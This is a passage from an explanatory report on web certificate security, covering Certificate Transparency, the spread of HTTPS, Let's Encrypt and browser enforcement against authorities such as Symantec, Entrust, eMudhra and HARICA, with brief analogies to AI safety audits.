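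Supervision was poor, and improving it would have lowered the risk at each authority. But as the calculation for 100 authorities shows, that offers little reassurance while any one of them can sign for any site. Engineers at Google and elsewhere therefore worked on ways to stop or expose false certificates even after an authority had failed.

### Key pinning for everyone

Chrome's list of keys worked well for Google, which controlled both the browser and the websites. In 2015, the IETF published a standard, HTTP Public Key Pinning, to offer the same protection to any site. A website could send the browser fingerprints of its keys and a period during which the browser should accept no others. The first visit had no protection, but on later visits within that period the browser refused any certificate chain that contained none of those keys, so a certificate wrongly issued by another authority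 would not work.

Pinning was dangerous for the sites that used it. Suppose bank.example pins its keys for a year and then loses them. It can get a new, valid certificate within minutes, but its regular customers' browsers will reject that certificate until the pins expire. The bank can't remove the pins itself, because it would have to send the instruction over a connection that those browsers block. The standard required every site to list a backup key, but this helps only if the site keeps that key somewhere safe. An intruder who took over a website for an afternoon could also pin his own keys, lock out the owner for months and demand a ransom.

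Few sites took the risk of using the standard. Google announced in 2017 that Chrome would drop it, and removed it in early 2019. Chrome kept its built-in list, which Google could correct with a software update.

### Certificate Transparency

The other idea was to let authorities keep signing for any domain but make every certificate public. Ben Laurie and Adam Langley of Google proposed this shortly after the DigiNotar affair, and the IETF published the first specification of the system, Certificate Transparency, in 2013. Fox-IT had to guess the number of false certificates because the record was only on the authority's own servers. Certificate Transparency fixes this by also keeping the record in public logs.

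A log relies on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short number of fixed length. Changing the data changes the number, and nobody has a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same one. Suppose a log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D. The log computes a hash for each, and then combines them in pairs:

- left = hash of (hash A, hash B)
- right = hash of (hash C, hash D)
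- top = hash of (left, right)

The log's operator signs the top hash and publishes it. To prove that C is in the log, the operator needs to supply only two hashes, *left* and the hash of D, which together are called an inclusion proof. Anyone can then hash C, combine the result with the hash of D to get *right*, combine *left* with *right*, and compare the result with the published top hash. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes. For a billion certificates (about 2^30), a proof takes about 30 hashes, which fit in less than a kilobyte.

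The same structure makes the log append-only. If the operator changes or deletes an old entry, the top hash no longer matches the one that other people saved. As the log grows, a similar short proof shows that the new tree still contains the old one unaltered. DigiNotar's intruder could edit the company's records and leave investigators unsure what was missing, whereas edits to a public log can be detected because outsiders already hold a signed copy of the earlier top hash.

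An authority sends each new certificate to several logs before it issues the final version. Adding an entry to the tree takes time, so each log immediately returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a set period, usually 24 hours. The authority places these promises inside the certificate. When a browser connects to the site, it checks the logs' signatures on them with keys it already stores, so it need not contact anyone else.

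The browser then has only the log's signed promise to include the certificate, without proof that it was included. A dishonest operator could sign the promise and leave the certificate out, or show one version of the log to the public and another to a victim. A browser could request an inclusion proof from the log, but that would tell the operator which site the user was visiting. Chrome's policy in 2018 instead required promises from at least two logs, one run by Google and one by another operator, so that a single corrupt operator could not hide a certificate. An operator that breaks its promise also leaves signed evidence of having done so.

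Independent programs called monitors download every new entry in a log, check that the log has not changed or removed earlier entries, and search for particular domain names. The owner of a domain can set up a monitor to send an alert whenever a certificate for it appears. In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had never requested. Symantec, a certificate authority, had issued it, and more discoveries of this kind later contributed to browsers' decisions to stop trusting Symantec's certificates.

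Authorities had little reason to publish all their certificates until browsers required it. Chrome first required logging in 2015, for certificates that name an organisation verified under the strictest rules. It extended the requirement to all certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and from that July it showed a warning when a site presented a new certificate without valid promises from logs to record it. Apple adopted a similar rule that October. Website owners lost a little secrecy, since anyone can search the logs for the names of unannounced products or internal servers.

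Under these rules, Chrome would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's certificate for google.com if it was unlogged, and Google would probably have noticed a logged one within a day or so instead of after 50 days. But logging does not stop an authority from issuing a false certificate. An attacker can use it until the website's owner notices, the authority revokes it and browsers act on the revocation, and stealing one dissident's password takes only minutes. The owner of a small website who has never heard of monitors may not notice at all.

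### What would an AI log contain?

An AI developer could use a log of this kind to record a hash of the exact model it tested, the version of a safety filter in use on a given day, or a signed test report. The log would expose anyone who later swapped the model or quietly withdrew the report. It is much less clear who could recognise a false entry. The owner of a domain knows whether a certificate for it is genuine and has a strong reason to care, and an AI auditor could likewise spot a report forged in its name. But nobody is in a similar position to notice that a genuine report has reached the wrong conclusion. DigiNotar's auditor had given the company a favourable report, and a public log would have preserved that report without revealing the weak password.

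## How free certificates, browsers and mandates spread encryption, 2014 to 2026

Public logs made false certificates easier to catch, but in 2014 most websites still had no certificate. About six years later, nearly every page opened in Chrome was encrypted. Over those years, surveillance and tampering gave site owners stronger reasons to encrypt, certificates became free and automatic, browsers began to penalize sites without them, and the US government ordered its own agencies to encrypt their sites.

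### What the figures count

The share of the web that uses HTTPS depends heavily on what one counts. A few huge sites account for much of what people read, so most page views can be encrypted even when most websites are not. The share of page views also depends on how people browse, as Felt, Barnes and colleagues (2017) explain in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*. If one user searches on Google, which is encrypted, and opens nine unencrypted results in new tabs, only one of the ten pages loaded uses HTTPS. If another user reads the same nine results in a single tab and returns to Google after each one, about half of the pages loaded use HTTPS.

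The table below combines several series. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), from Google's Chrome security team, summarizes Google's public report on the pages that Chrome loads. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG, 2019), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, gave a worldwide share of page loads in its annual report, and the programmer Willison (2025) passed on ISRG's later figure for Firefox. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2017) covered the year in which HTTPS overtook HTTP. *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026), from APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, counts websites.

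| When | Share using HTTPS | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | about 20% | Web traffic on one network link in Japan | Felt and colleagues |
| 2015 | 30–45% | Pages loaded in Chrome | Thompson and colleagues |
| Start of 2016 | 39% | Firefox traffic | Willison |
| April 2016 | 30% | Sites, out of about a million, that worked over HTTPS | Felt and colleagues |
| February 2017 | 40% | The same | Felt and colleagues |
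| February 2017 | about 50% | Internet traffic | EFF |
| End of 2017 | 66% | Web pages | EFF |
| 2019 | over 80% | Page loads worldwide | ISRG |
| About 2020 | 95–99% | Pages loaded in Chrome | Thompson and colleagues |
| December 2025 | about 80% | Firefox traffic | Willison |
| February 2026 | at least 88% | Websites | APNIC |

Chrome's share is well above Firefox's. The two browsers have different users, and Firefox's figure may be less representative because in 2017 only 0.7% of people with its ordinary version had agreed to share such data.

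Small sites lagged far behind large ones. In February 2017, 87% of the 100 most popular sites worked over HTTPS, but only 10% of the top million used it by default. Encryption also varied by country. That month, 63% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows were encrypted in the United States, compared with 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea.

The share of Chrome page loads that use HTTPS has barely moved since 2020. Much of the remainder is not on the public web but at private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. On Linux, 84% of page loads used HTTPS in 2025, or nearly 97% when Thompson and colleagues left out private addresses.

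### Stronger reasons to encrypt

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency. They described the mass collection of internet traffic. That October the *Washington Post* reported that the agency and its British counterpart were tapping the private links between Google's data centres, and between Yahoo's. An agency that collects traffic in bulk can use a record of which news articles somebody reads, even though it is of little use to a card thief. In May 2014 the IETF declared pervasive monitoring an attack that the designers of its protocols should try to resist.

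Some of those who could read unencrypted traffic were also changing it. The phone company Verizon added a tracking code to its customers' unencrypted requests. In 2015 a Chinese system that researchers named the Great Cannon altered unencrypted traffic so that visitors' browsers joined an attack on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This gave even a gardening blog a reason to encrypt, because someone between the blog and its readers could insert advertisements or malicious code.

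The movement to encrypt the web began before the disclosures. Google had encrypted Gmail by default since January 2010. In 2012, one group at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and another at Mozilla were working on automatic certificates. The two groups joined forces in May 2013, a month before the first newspaper stories, according to *Let’s Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019). The stories probably won the project allies and made encryption easier to argue for inside large companies, but it is hard to tell how many sites switched because of them.

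### Let's Encrypt

In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain name, and $766 for a wildcard certificate, which covers every address directly under a domain. One of them, Symantec, charged $597 extra for a more modern type of key. Another authority, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011 but charged to revoke them. That became a serious problem in 2014, when a bug called Heartbleed exposed private keys and many sites needed to revoke their certificates at once.

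Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015. It charges nothing, and no person takes part in issuing a certificate. A program on the website's server deals with the authority through a protocol called ACME (Automated Certificate Management Environment). For bank.example, the exchange would go like this:

1. The program creates a pair of keys for its account and sends the public one to the authority. It signs its later messages with the private key, so it needs no password.
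2. It orders a certificate for bank.example.
3. The authority replies with a random value and a list of ways to prove control of the domain.
4. The program places a file at a fixed location on the bank's site. The file contains the random value and a fingerprint of the account key.
5. The authority fetches the file. If the contents match, whoever holds the account key can evidently change what bank.example publishes.
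6. The program creates a second pair of keys, for the site itself, and sends the public one in a signed request. The authority signs the certificate and the program collects it.

Some programs, such as Certbot from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also install the certificate and adjust the server's settings. The certificate lasts 90 days, and the program requests a new one before it expires. Let's Encrypt chose 90 days partly to encourage automatic renewal, since few people would want to renew by hand every three months.

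An applicant can also prove control of a domain by adding the random value to its DNS records, and must do so for a wildcard certificate. In the 90 days before 22 September 2019, programs completed 266 million checks of domain control, 86% of them with a file.

The authority has to fetch the file before the site has a certificate, so it cannot use TLS to confirm that it has reached the right computer. An attacker who can divert the authority's request can answer it and obtain a false certificate. In 2019 Let's Encrypt was testing a partial remedy, in which it checks from several networks at once and most of them have to agree. An early version of the protocol included another check that was unsafe on servers shared by many customers. In 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén showed that one customer could use it to get a certificate for another customer's site, and Let's Encrypt turned it off.

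A new certificate authority also needs browsers to trust it, and old phones can go years without an updated list of trusted roots. Let's Encrypt looked into buying an established root for an estimated $1 million to $8 million. Instead, it persuaded an existing authority, IdenTrust, to sign its intermediate certificate, so nearly every browser accepted its certificates from the first day. Aas and colleagues contrast this with DANE, a 2012 standard that lets a domain publish its own keys through DNSSEC. DANE would have needed new software in every browser, and no major browser supported it.

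Automation made it possible for ISRG to give certificates away with a small budget and staff: it spent about $3 million in 2018 and had 13 full-time employees in May 2019. Free certificates also made automation much more useful, because a company that hosts millions of small sites could not easily have collected a separate payment for each one. By 2019 around 200 hosting companies, including Squarespace and WordPress, had built Let's Encrypt into their services. A plug-in for cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies offer their customers, had obtained the certificates for about half of the domains that used Let's Encrypt. Many of those domains' owners probably never knew they had a certificate.

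Let's Encrypt issued its millionth certificate in March 2016, according to ISRG's *10 years* (2025). By September 2018 it was issuing a million a day, and by late 2025 often ten million a day. Aas and colleagues counted 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names by January 2019, when Let's Encrypt had more valid certificates than all other authorities combined. ISRG's latest annual report (2025) gives totals of over seven billion certificates issued and 700 million domains served. The count of certificates overstates the growth, since a site with 90-day certificates needs at least four a year. APNIC's figure, which is easier to interpret, is that over 60% of the sites that use TLS have a certificate from Let's Encrypt.

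### Pressure from browsers

Browser makers began by reserving new features for encrypted sites. Service workers, which let a website keep working offline, were available only over HTTPS. In April 2016 Chrome stopped giving a user's location to unencrypted pages.

Speed was probably the biggest attraction. In May 2015 the IETF published HTTP/2, a new version of HTTP that lets a browser fetch many files at once over one connection, which makes most pages load faster. The standard permits unencrypted connections, but the main browsers supported it only over TLS. Site owners had long thought encryption slowed a site down, and now they needed it to use the faster protocol. Google had also given encrypted sites a very slight advantage in its search rankings since August 2014.

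Browsers also reduced the risk from an unencrypted first request, which had let an attacker block the redirect to bank.example's encrypted page. A site can send browsers an instruction, called HTTP Strict Transport Security, to use only HTTPS for that site on later visits. Browser makers also include a built-in list of sites to treat this way from the first visit. Few sites used either protection at first. In February 2017, 3% of the million sites that Felt and colleagues examined sent the instruction, and 0.3% were on the list.

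In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began to warn users who were about to enter a password or card number on an unencrypted page. That October Chrome extended the warning to unencrypted pages where the user typed any text. In July 2018 it began labelling every plain HTTP page "Not secure" in the address bar.

### The federal mandate

In June 2015 the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to serve all their public websites only over HTTPS by the end of 2016. *Tracking the US government's progress on moving HTTPS* (2017), by 18F, a government office that built digital services, reported just after the deadline that HTTPS had gone from a clear minority of the executive branch's .gov domains to a clear majority. The government was also ahead of the private sector.

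The order came six months before Let's Encrypt opened, but agencies had until a year after the opening to comply. 18F advised those that still had gaps to use cheap or free certificates. The technology already worked and the government controlled the computers, as with the mandate that moved ARPANET to TCP/IP.

### Chrome asks first

By 2020 growth in HTTPS use had levelled off, and owners of sites that still used HTTP had little reason to switch quickly. In 2022 Chrome added an optional setting that tries HTTPS for every connection and asks the user before falling back to HTTP. Google turned the setting on in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's stricter protection against dangerous sites, and made it the default for everyone in October.

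*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the "Not secure" label was too weak. Users often overlook it. Chrome cannot show it when an unencrypted page immediately redirects to an encrypted one, although an attacker can interfere with the unencrypted connection. Most seriously, the label appears only after Chrome has connected, when somebody may already have read the request or put malicious code into the reply. High overall adoption of encryption does not help much, because an attacker needs only one unencrypted page load.

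The user can still choose to continue. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, reports that Chrome then remembers the choice until the user has stayed away from the site for at least two weeks. Chrome makes an exception for private addresses such as 192.168.0.1, which many home routers share. Nobody owns these addresses, so no authority can check who controls them. In early data from the rollout, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more.

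Before the change, Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads. Thompson and colleagues report that the switch was not especially hard for many of these companies, which had simply not given it attention. Many were using HTTP only to redirect visitors to an HTTPS page.

### Which cause did the most

Bucknall and colleagues credit the spread of encryption to free tools, browser warnings and the federal mandate together. The evidence makes it possible to separate their effects a little, mainly because the three causes should have affected different sites.

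Free, automatic certificates are the best explanation for the spread of encryption among small sites. In *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018) scanned a million sites in August 2017 and looked separately at those below the 10,000 most popular. Cloudflare, a service that speeds up and protects websites, turned on HTTPS automatically at no charge, and 80.6% of the smaller sites using it supported HTTPS. The share was 23.8% at GoDaddy, which charged for HTTPS on most of its plans, and 25.4% among sites that ran their own servers. Browsers gave all of these sites the same warnings, so the warnings cannot explain the gap.

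This is a correlation, and owners who cared about security may have chosen Cloudflare for that reason. The French host OVH also doesn't fit the pattern. It enabled HTTPS automatically for new sites, but only 49% of its smaller customers had it, about the same as at Digital Ocean, where customers had to set it up themselves. Price seems to have mattered too. Among smaller sites that changed certificate authority, 29% moved to the free Let's Encrypt, compared with 7.7% among the top 10,000.

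A free tool was much less effective when site owners had to run it themselves. Certbot worked with the two most common kinds of server software, yet Mirian and colleagues found almost no relationship between running supported software and using HTTPS. Newer sites were hardly more likely to use HTTPS than older ones, so the closure of old sites would not fix the problem.

Free certificates explain much less of the rise in page loads, which depends mostly on large sites. Companies that run such sites are unlikely to have delayed encryption to save $178 on a certificate. None of the 100 most popular sites used a Let's Encrypt certificate until Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, switched in July 2019. That September, Let's Encrypt's certificates secured only 3.7% of new encrypted connections in a test version of Firefox.

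Aas and colleagues also followed 141,000 sites that stayed among the top million from 2015 to 2019. The number without HTTPS fell from 62,142 to 20,362. Let's Encrypt had 30,229 of the sites by the end, so even if all of those had been new to HTTPS, more than 11,000 others must have adopted it with a certificate from another authority. Three-quarters of these Let's Encrypt sites had previously had a certificate from someone else. Some of the other certificates were also free, since Cloudflare had been giving them to its customers since 2014.

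Something else must have moved the large sites. Felt and colleagues credit public demand and the wish to use features that required HTTPS, but they did not measure either effect. The "Not secure" label on all HTTP pages, introduced in July 2018, came too late to explain most of the change. If the figures from Willison, EFF and ISRG are comparable, HTTPS rose from 39% at the start of 2016 to 66% at the end of 2017 and a little over 80% in 2019, so about two-thirds of the rise came before the label. But Google had announced in September 2016 that it planned to label all HTTP pages eventually, and a large company could well have acted on that announcement.

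The mandate's effect is clearest inside the government. Federal agencies faced the same browser warnings and could get the same free certificates as private companies, but they adopted encryption faster. There is little evidence that the mandate caused anyone else to switch.

The rest is very hard to attribute to any one cause, because the faster protocol, the free certificates, the search ranking and the first warnings all arrived within about three years, and each made the others more effective. To isolate the effect of the warnings, browser makers would have had to show them on only a random half of unencrypted sites.

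### Enforcement after compliance became cheap

The order of events is clearer than how much each one contributed to the spread of encryption. Browser makers rewarded sites for using encryption while it was still rare, then warned users about the riskiest unencrypted pages once free certificates were available. They labelled all HTTP pages "not secure" when most page loads were already encrypted, and asked users for permission before loading HTTP pages only when almost all page loads were encrypted.

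If Chrome had asked for permission before every unencrypted page in 2015, the question would have appeared for 55 to 70 of every 100 pages. Users would have learned to click through it or changed browser. With 98% of pages encrypted, it appears for two in 100, and fewer if Chrome remembers earlier answers. Felt and colleagues worried in 2017 that people might stop noticing a frightening symbol they saw all the time. They also pointed out that a worldwide policy would affect countries such as Japan and South Korea most.

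An enforcer also needs less force when compliance is cheap. In the earlier example, a blog gained 1 from encrypting but paid 3, so a browser would have had to impose a penalty of more than 2. If a hosting company cuts the cost to 0.5, the blog gains from encrypting even without a penalty, and a mild warning is enough for an owner who had never got round to it. An app store or government that refused AI products without proof of safety would be enforcing before compliance was cheap, unless developers already had a low-cost and largely automatic way to produce the proof.

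### The padlock

For years banks and security advisers told people to look for the padlock in the address bar before typing a password. This advice was tolerable while few sites had certificates, because fake bank sites often lacked one. But many people took the padlock to mean that the site itself was trustworthy.

At first Google made Chrome's green padlock more prominent by adding the word "Secure" beside it. But criminals could get free certificates as easily as everyone else. Aas and colleagues write that by 2019 more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS by some measures, and that many had certificates from Let's Encrypt.

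Some critics wanted Let's Encrypt to refuse such sites. For a time, it checked each domain against Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing a certificate, but it later stopped. An authority can only grant or withhold a certificate for a whole domain, so a major news site could lose its encryption because one advertisement on one page contained malware. Browsers can block just the affected page.

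Browser makers gradually stopped marking encrypted sites as secure and began marking unencrypted sites as not secure. Chrome began labelling all HTTP pages this way in July 2018, and two months later it dropped the word "Secure" and the green colour from HTTPS pages. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants correctly understood what the padlock meant. In September 2023 Chrome replaced the padlock with an icon of two sliders, which opens the site's settings and does not suggest that the site is safe. Google explained that HTTPS had become the norm and that nearly all phishing sites used it too.

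A badge for AI products that pass a narrow safety test could mislead people in the same way, especially while few products have one. The old advice about the lock has also stayed in use longer than the icon. A banner on US government websites, including the National Science Foundation's page for *Let's Encrypt*, still describes a lock as a sign that the reader has "safely connected to the .gov website".

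## How browsers police certificate authorities and replace weak parts, 2015 to 2026

Once nearly every website used HTTPS, nearly all of them needed a certificate from an authority that browsers trusted. A browser maker that stops trusting an authority can end that authority's certificate business within months, but may also break the sites of customers who did nothing wrong. Browser makers have had to learn to use this power without cutting off large parts of the web.

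### How a root program works

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla run the most important root programs. An authority that wants to join publishes a policy stating how it checks applicants, guards its keys and fills in its certificates. It also submits reports from outside auditors. The program's staff review the application, and in some programs anyone can question the authority on a public mailing list. Admission often takes more than a year.

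Auditors return every year after that. DigiNotar had passed its audits, so root programs also require authorities to report their mistakes in public. An authority that breaks a rule opens a ticket on Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker. It has 14 days to explain in full what happened, why its controls missed the problem and what it will change. Researchers, rival authorities and browser staff ask questions on the ticket, and outsiders are often the first to spot the mistake.

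The authority must also revoke the faulty certificates. The CA/Browser Forum's rules allow 24 hours in the most serious cases, such as a stolen private key, and five days for most other violations, whether or not the fault endangers anyone.

Browser makers can penalize a certificate authority without removing it entirely. They can require extra logging, restrict the authority to the web addresses of one country, or reject only the certificates it issues after a certain date. An authority can argue its case in public, but no independent body hears appeals.

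### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

Symantec was the hardest test of this system. It had bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010 and also sold certificates under the names GeoTrust, Thawte and RapidSSL. Google estimated that Symantec's certificates made up more than 30% of the valid certificates on the web in 2015.

In September 2015, Google found a google.com certificate in the public logs that Symantec had issued without Google's knowledge. Symantec dismissed several employees and said that staff had made 23 test certificates without telling the domain owners. Google's engineers searched the logs for a few minutes and found more. Symantec looked again and found another 164 for real domains and 2,458 for unregistered ones. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016, almost two years before Google required this of all authorities.

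In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found more suspicious Symantec certificates in the logs. Symantec traced them to CrossCert, a Korean company that it allowed to check applicants on its behalf, much as Comodo had done with its partners. Symantec counted 127 certificates that it knew were wrongly issued. Google said that at least 30,000 were in doubt, because it counted those that CrossCert and three other partners had handled. Symantec had supervised the partners so poorly that nobody could show they had done the checks.

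If Chrome had rejected all of Symantec's certificates overnight, its users would have met warnings across much of the web, and many might have switched to another browser. In March 2017 Google proposed to shorten the accepted life of the certificates in stages. Symantec called Google's claims exaggerated and misleading. After four months of public argument, Google settled on a plan with three dates:

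- From December 2017, Chrome would accept new Symantec certificates only if an independent authority issued them from its own systems.
- From April 2018, it would reject certificates issued before June 2016, when Symantec had begun to log everything.
- From October 2018, it would reject all certificates from Symantec's old systems.

Symantec agreed in August 2017 to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, rather than build new systems of its own. It received $950 million and a stake of about 30% in DigiCert, which then replaced customers' certificates at no charge. Some sites still missed the deadline. Mozilla had also planned to finish withdrawing trust from the old certificates in October 2018, but more than 1% of the million most popular sites still used them, so it waited until December.

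Browsers could therefore remove even a certificate authority as big as Symantec, but it took three years from the first discovery. Meanwhile, browsers kept accepting certificates that Google did not consider properly checked. The removal also depended on a competitor with enough capacity to take over Symantec's customers.

### Entrust, 2024

Google removed Entrust, which supplied many banks and governments, with much less disruption. In early 2024 Entrust found that about 26,000 of its certificates lacked a required link to its policy. It was slow to stop issuing them and did not revoke them on time, arguing that revoking them would disrupt its customers. In June Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing years of unkept promises to improve. Mozilla and Apple set similar cutoff dates, and Entrust later sold its public certificate business to another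 authority, Sectigo.

Chrome enforced the cutoff by rejecting Entrust certificates whose earliest signed timestamp from a public log was after 11 November 2024. Older certificates worked until they expired, so the cutoff didn't immediately break any sites. A log's timestamp is more reliable than the date an authority writes in its own certificates, because the authority can't backdate the timestamp without the log operator's help. In 2016, Mozilla found that the Chinese authority WoSign had backdated certificates to evade a different deadline.

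Google removed Entrust because it no longer trusted the company to follow rules and correct its mistakes, though nobody was known to have impersonated a website because of Entrust's missing links.

### The private key that was the number four

In October 2026 browser makers faced a much more dangerous failure. A researcher discovered that anyone could work out the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. Six could sign certificates for websites and two for software publishers, according to Kumar (2026) in *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates*.

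These keys used an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding one point to another. The private key is a secret number *k*, and the public key is *kG*, the sum of *k* copies of a publicly known starting point *G*. For eMudhra's type of key, *k* should be a random number of up to 384 bits, which leaves about 4 × 10^115 possibilities. *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026) reported that one of eMudhra's private keys was 4, and others were 56 and 115. To find the key 4, an attacker only had to calculate *G*, 2*G*, 3*G* and 4*G* and compare each with the public key printed in the certificate. *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (Markovic, 2026) put the time needed to recover the keys at under a second.

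eMudhra had created the keys on 30 April 2025 at a key ceremony, a formal procedure for making an authority's most valuable keys. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, quotes the company's preliminary explanation. Staff first generated sound keys inside secure hardware. They then rehearsed exporting and re-importing them, because some customers wanted the keys held in the United States or Europe. The rehearsal left a second, weak set of keys with the same labels, and staff certified the weak set by mistake. Hochstein points out that both the location requirement and the rehearsal were supposed to improve security.

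The weak keys remained for 18 months, through two independent audits. Late paperwork attracted more attention. In a public incident report, eMudhra (2025) admitted disclosing an issuing certificate three days late and judged that the delay posed no security risk. eMudhra had generated that certificate on the day of the flawed ceremony, but it is unclear whether the certificate was one of the eight. A program can easily check for late filings, and one could also have tested published keys for tiny numbers, but apparently nobody ran that test, or at least nobody reported the result.

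The researcher, who goes by the name Wayne, proved the flaw by signing a short message with all eight keys. His report reached Google at 18:05 UTC on Saturday 17 October, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). Mozilla received a report at 20:06 and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's post to Mozilla's security mailing list, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. The dates below come from Jackson's website for affected users, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), and from anoni.net's *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026).

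| Date in 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Google blocks the certificates in Chrome, and Mozilla in Firefox |
| 18 October | eMudhra revokes them |
| 19 October | Apple blocks them on its devices |
| 20 October | Microsoft blocks them |
| 9 November | Apple fixes the command-line tools built into Macs |

### Why other software stayed exposed

Chrome and Firefox regularly download lists of revoked certificates from Google and Mozilla, so users were protected without updating or restarting anything. Google blocked the weak keys, which blocked every certificate that used them. This mattered because each of the six website intermediates existed in two versions, one signed by eMudhra's root and the other by Sectigo. Removing only eMudhra's root would have left the Sectigo-signed versions working.

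Many other programs make TLS connections, such as tools that install software and servers that exchange data with one another. They often carry their own copy of a list of trusted roots and never check whether an authority has revoked a certificate. On 20 October, Jackson's site listed 11 packages used by developers, with patches either released or in preparation. On a Mac, Safari was safe from 19 October, but curl, a built-in command-line program for fetching web addresses, used a separate file that Apple did not correct for another three weeks. In late October, Cloudflare was still tracking how much of the internet remained exposed (*4 real?*, 2026).

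Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype told Greig that most organisations have no inventory of these embedded lists. The flawed intermediates were due to expire in April 2040, so a forgotten device could accept forgeries for years. Mozilla removed eMudhra's root from the list it shares with other software makers, although this made some servers unreachable for people using those makers' software. A shared AI safeguard that developers copied into their products could be just as hard to correct.

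eMudhra says it knows of no misuse. That is fairly good evidence for Chrome, since a forged certificate would have needed promises from public logs and would probably have left a trace. It is much weaker evidence for programs that do not require logging, because an attacker could have used a forgery there without recording it anywhere public.

### The second eMudhra root

On 22 October eMudhra said it would leave the global certificate business, which brought in 1% of its revenue. Its chairman blamed "social media amplification" for the scrutiny. India's technology ministry defended the company and accused some social media accounts of fearmongering, while the country's cybersecurity agency warned that attackers could use the keys to steal passwords and money. Firefox users reported that two Indian government websites no longer loaded, and Mozilla's staff merged their complaints into the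 Bugzilla ticket *eMudhra* (2026).

By late October, eMudhra had moved US customers with about 30,800 certificates to another of its roots, G1. Root programs asked it to show that its other keys were safe. On 7 November, the company revoked eight more intermediates. Their keys were not weak, but they had passed through the memory of an ordinary program outside the secure hardware, so eMudhra could not show that it had followed its own rules.

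The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) announced that Chrome would reject G1 certificates logged after 16 November. The program's staff acted because eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the keys already known to be weak, though they had no proof that anyone could compute a G1 key. InCommon, which provides certificates to US universities, asked its members to replace affected certificates by the same date. If InCommon was the customer that eMudhra had just moved, as anoni.net infers, the universities had to change certificates twice in about a month.

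### HARICA and the cost of strict deadlines

Three months earlier, tens of thousands of websites had to replace certificates that posed no known danger. The certificates complied with Chrome's rules but broke the written policy of their issuer, HARICA, a Greek authority that serves universities and research networks.

Many website certificates carry a mark that also lets a server use them to identify itself when it connects to another server. To end this practice, Google told certificate authorities to remove the mark by 15 June 2026, and HARICA, one of those authorities, copied the date into its policy. When Google later moved the deadline to March 2027, HARICA's engineers adjusted their plans, but nobody corrected the policy. HARICA (2026) explained that staff had assumed a looser rule required no action. From 15 June, every new certificate with the mark violated HARICA's own policy, although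 Chrome still allowed it.

An outsider pointed out the error on 15 July. HARICA confirmed it within three minutes and corrected its policy the next day, after which it could again issue certificates with the mark. It still had to revoke the affected certificates it had already issued. Of these 66,105 certificates, 64,949 were still valid, and on 20 July HARICA revoked 63,525 of them in 17 minutes. Customers had to replace them with new certificates, which could contain the same mark.

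While reviewing the case, Google's staff also noticed that HARICA had stopped including an address for checking revocation in its certificates, though its own policy required one. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), written for Czech universities and research institutes, told administrators that all their server certificates issued from 27 March to 20 July would stop working on 25 July, including those they had just renewed because of the first error.

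HARICA then finished its report one day later than promised, and a commenter warned that missing the 14-day limit would count as a further incident. This strictness is hard to defend from the point of view of a university's IT staff, because the certificates identified the right websites and used sound keys, and the only immediate effect of revoking them was extra work and a risk of outages.

Google's staff called the errors entirely avoidable and argued that the deadlines were not the problem. They wanted software to check each certificate against the authority's policy before issuing it, and said in advance that they would not accept more training or human review as a remedy. HARICA's own research supports them on this point. It found 13 similar incidents at nine authorities over about five years, including one in which Let's Encrypt issued certificates that lasted one second longer than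 its policy allowed. Staff reviews had repeatedly missed such mismatches.

Allowing few exceptions also makes practical sense. An authority that can negotiate over harmless errors will probably try to negotiate over serious ones, as Entrust's customers gave it strong reason to do. An authority that has replaced 60,000 certificates in a week is also better prepared for a stolen key. But the burden is reasonable only where replacement is automatic. HARICA could prompt suitable programs on customers' servers to fetch new certificates before the deadline. Administrators who installed certificates by hand had a few days, including a weekend, and some then had to repeat the work.

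### The case for public control

CESNET told its users that Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla largely control the CA/Browser Forum. All four are American, and nobody elected them. Their decisions can interrupt a country's public services, which is why the Dutch government had to ask Microsoft to postpone an update in 2011. Google also has a conflict of interest. It launched its own certificate authority in January 2017, two months before it proposed to restrict Symantec, and the final plan exempted separately run intermediates belonging to Google and Apple. Google may still have been right about Symantec, but a public regulator would normally have to keep policing certificate authorities separate from running one.

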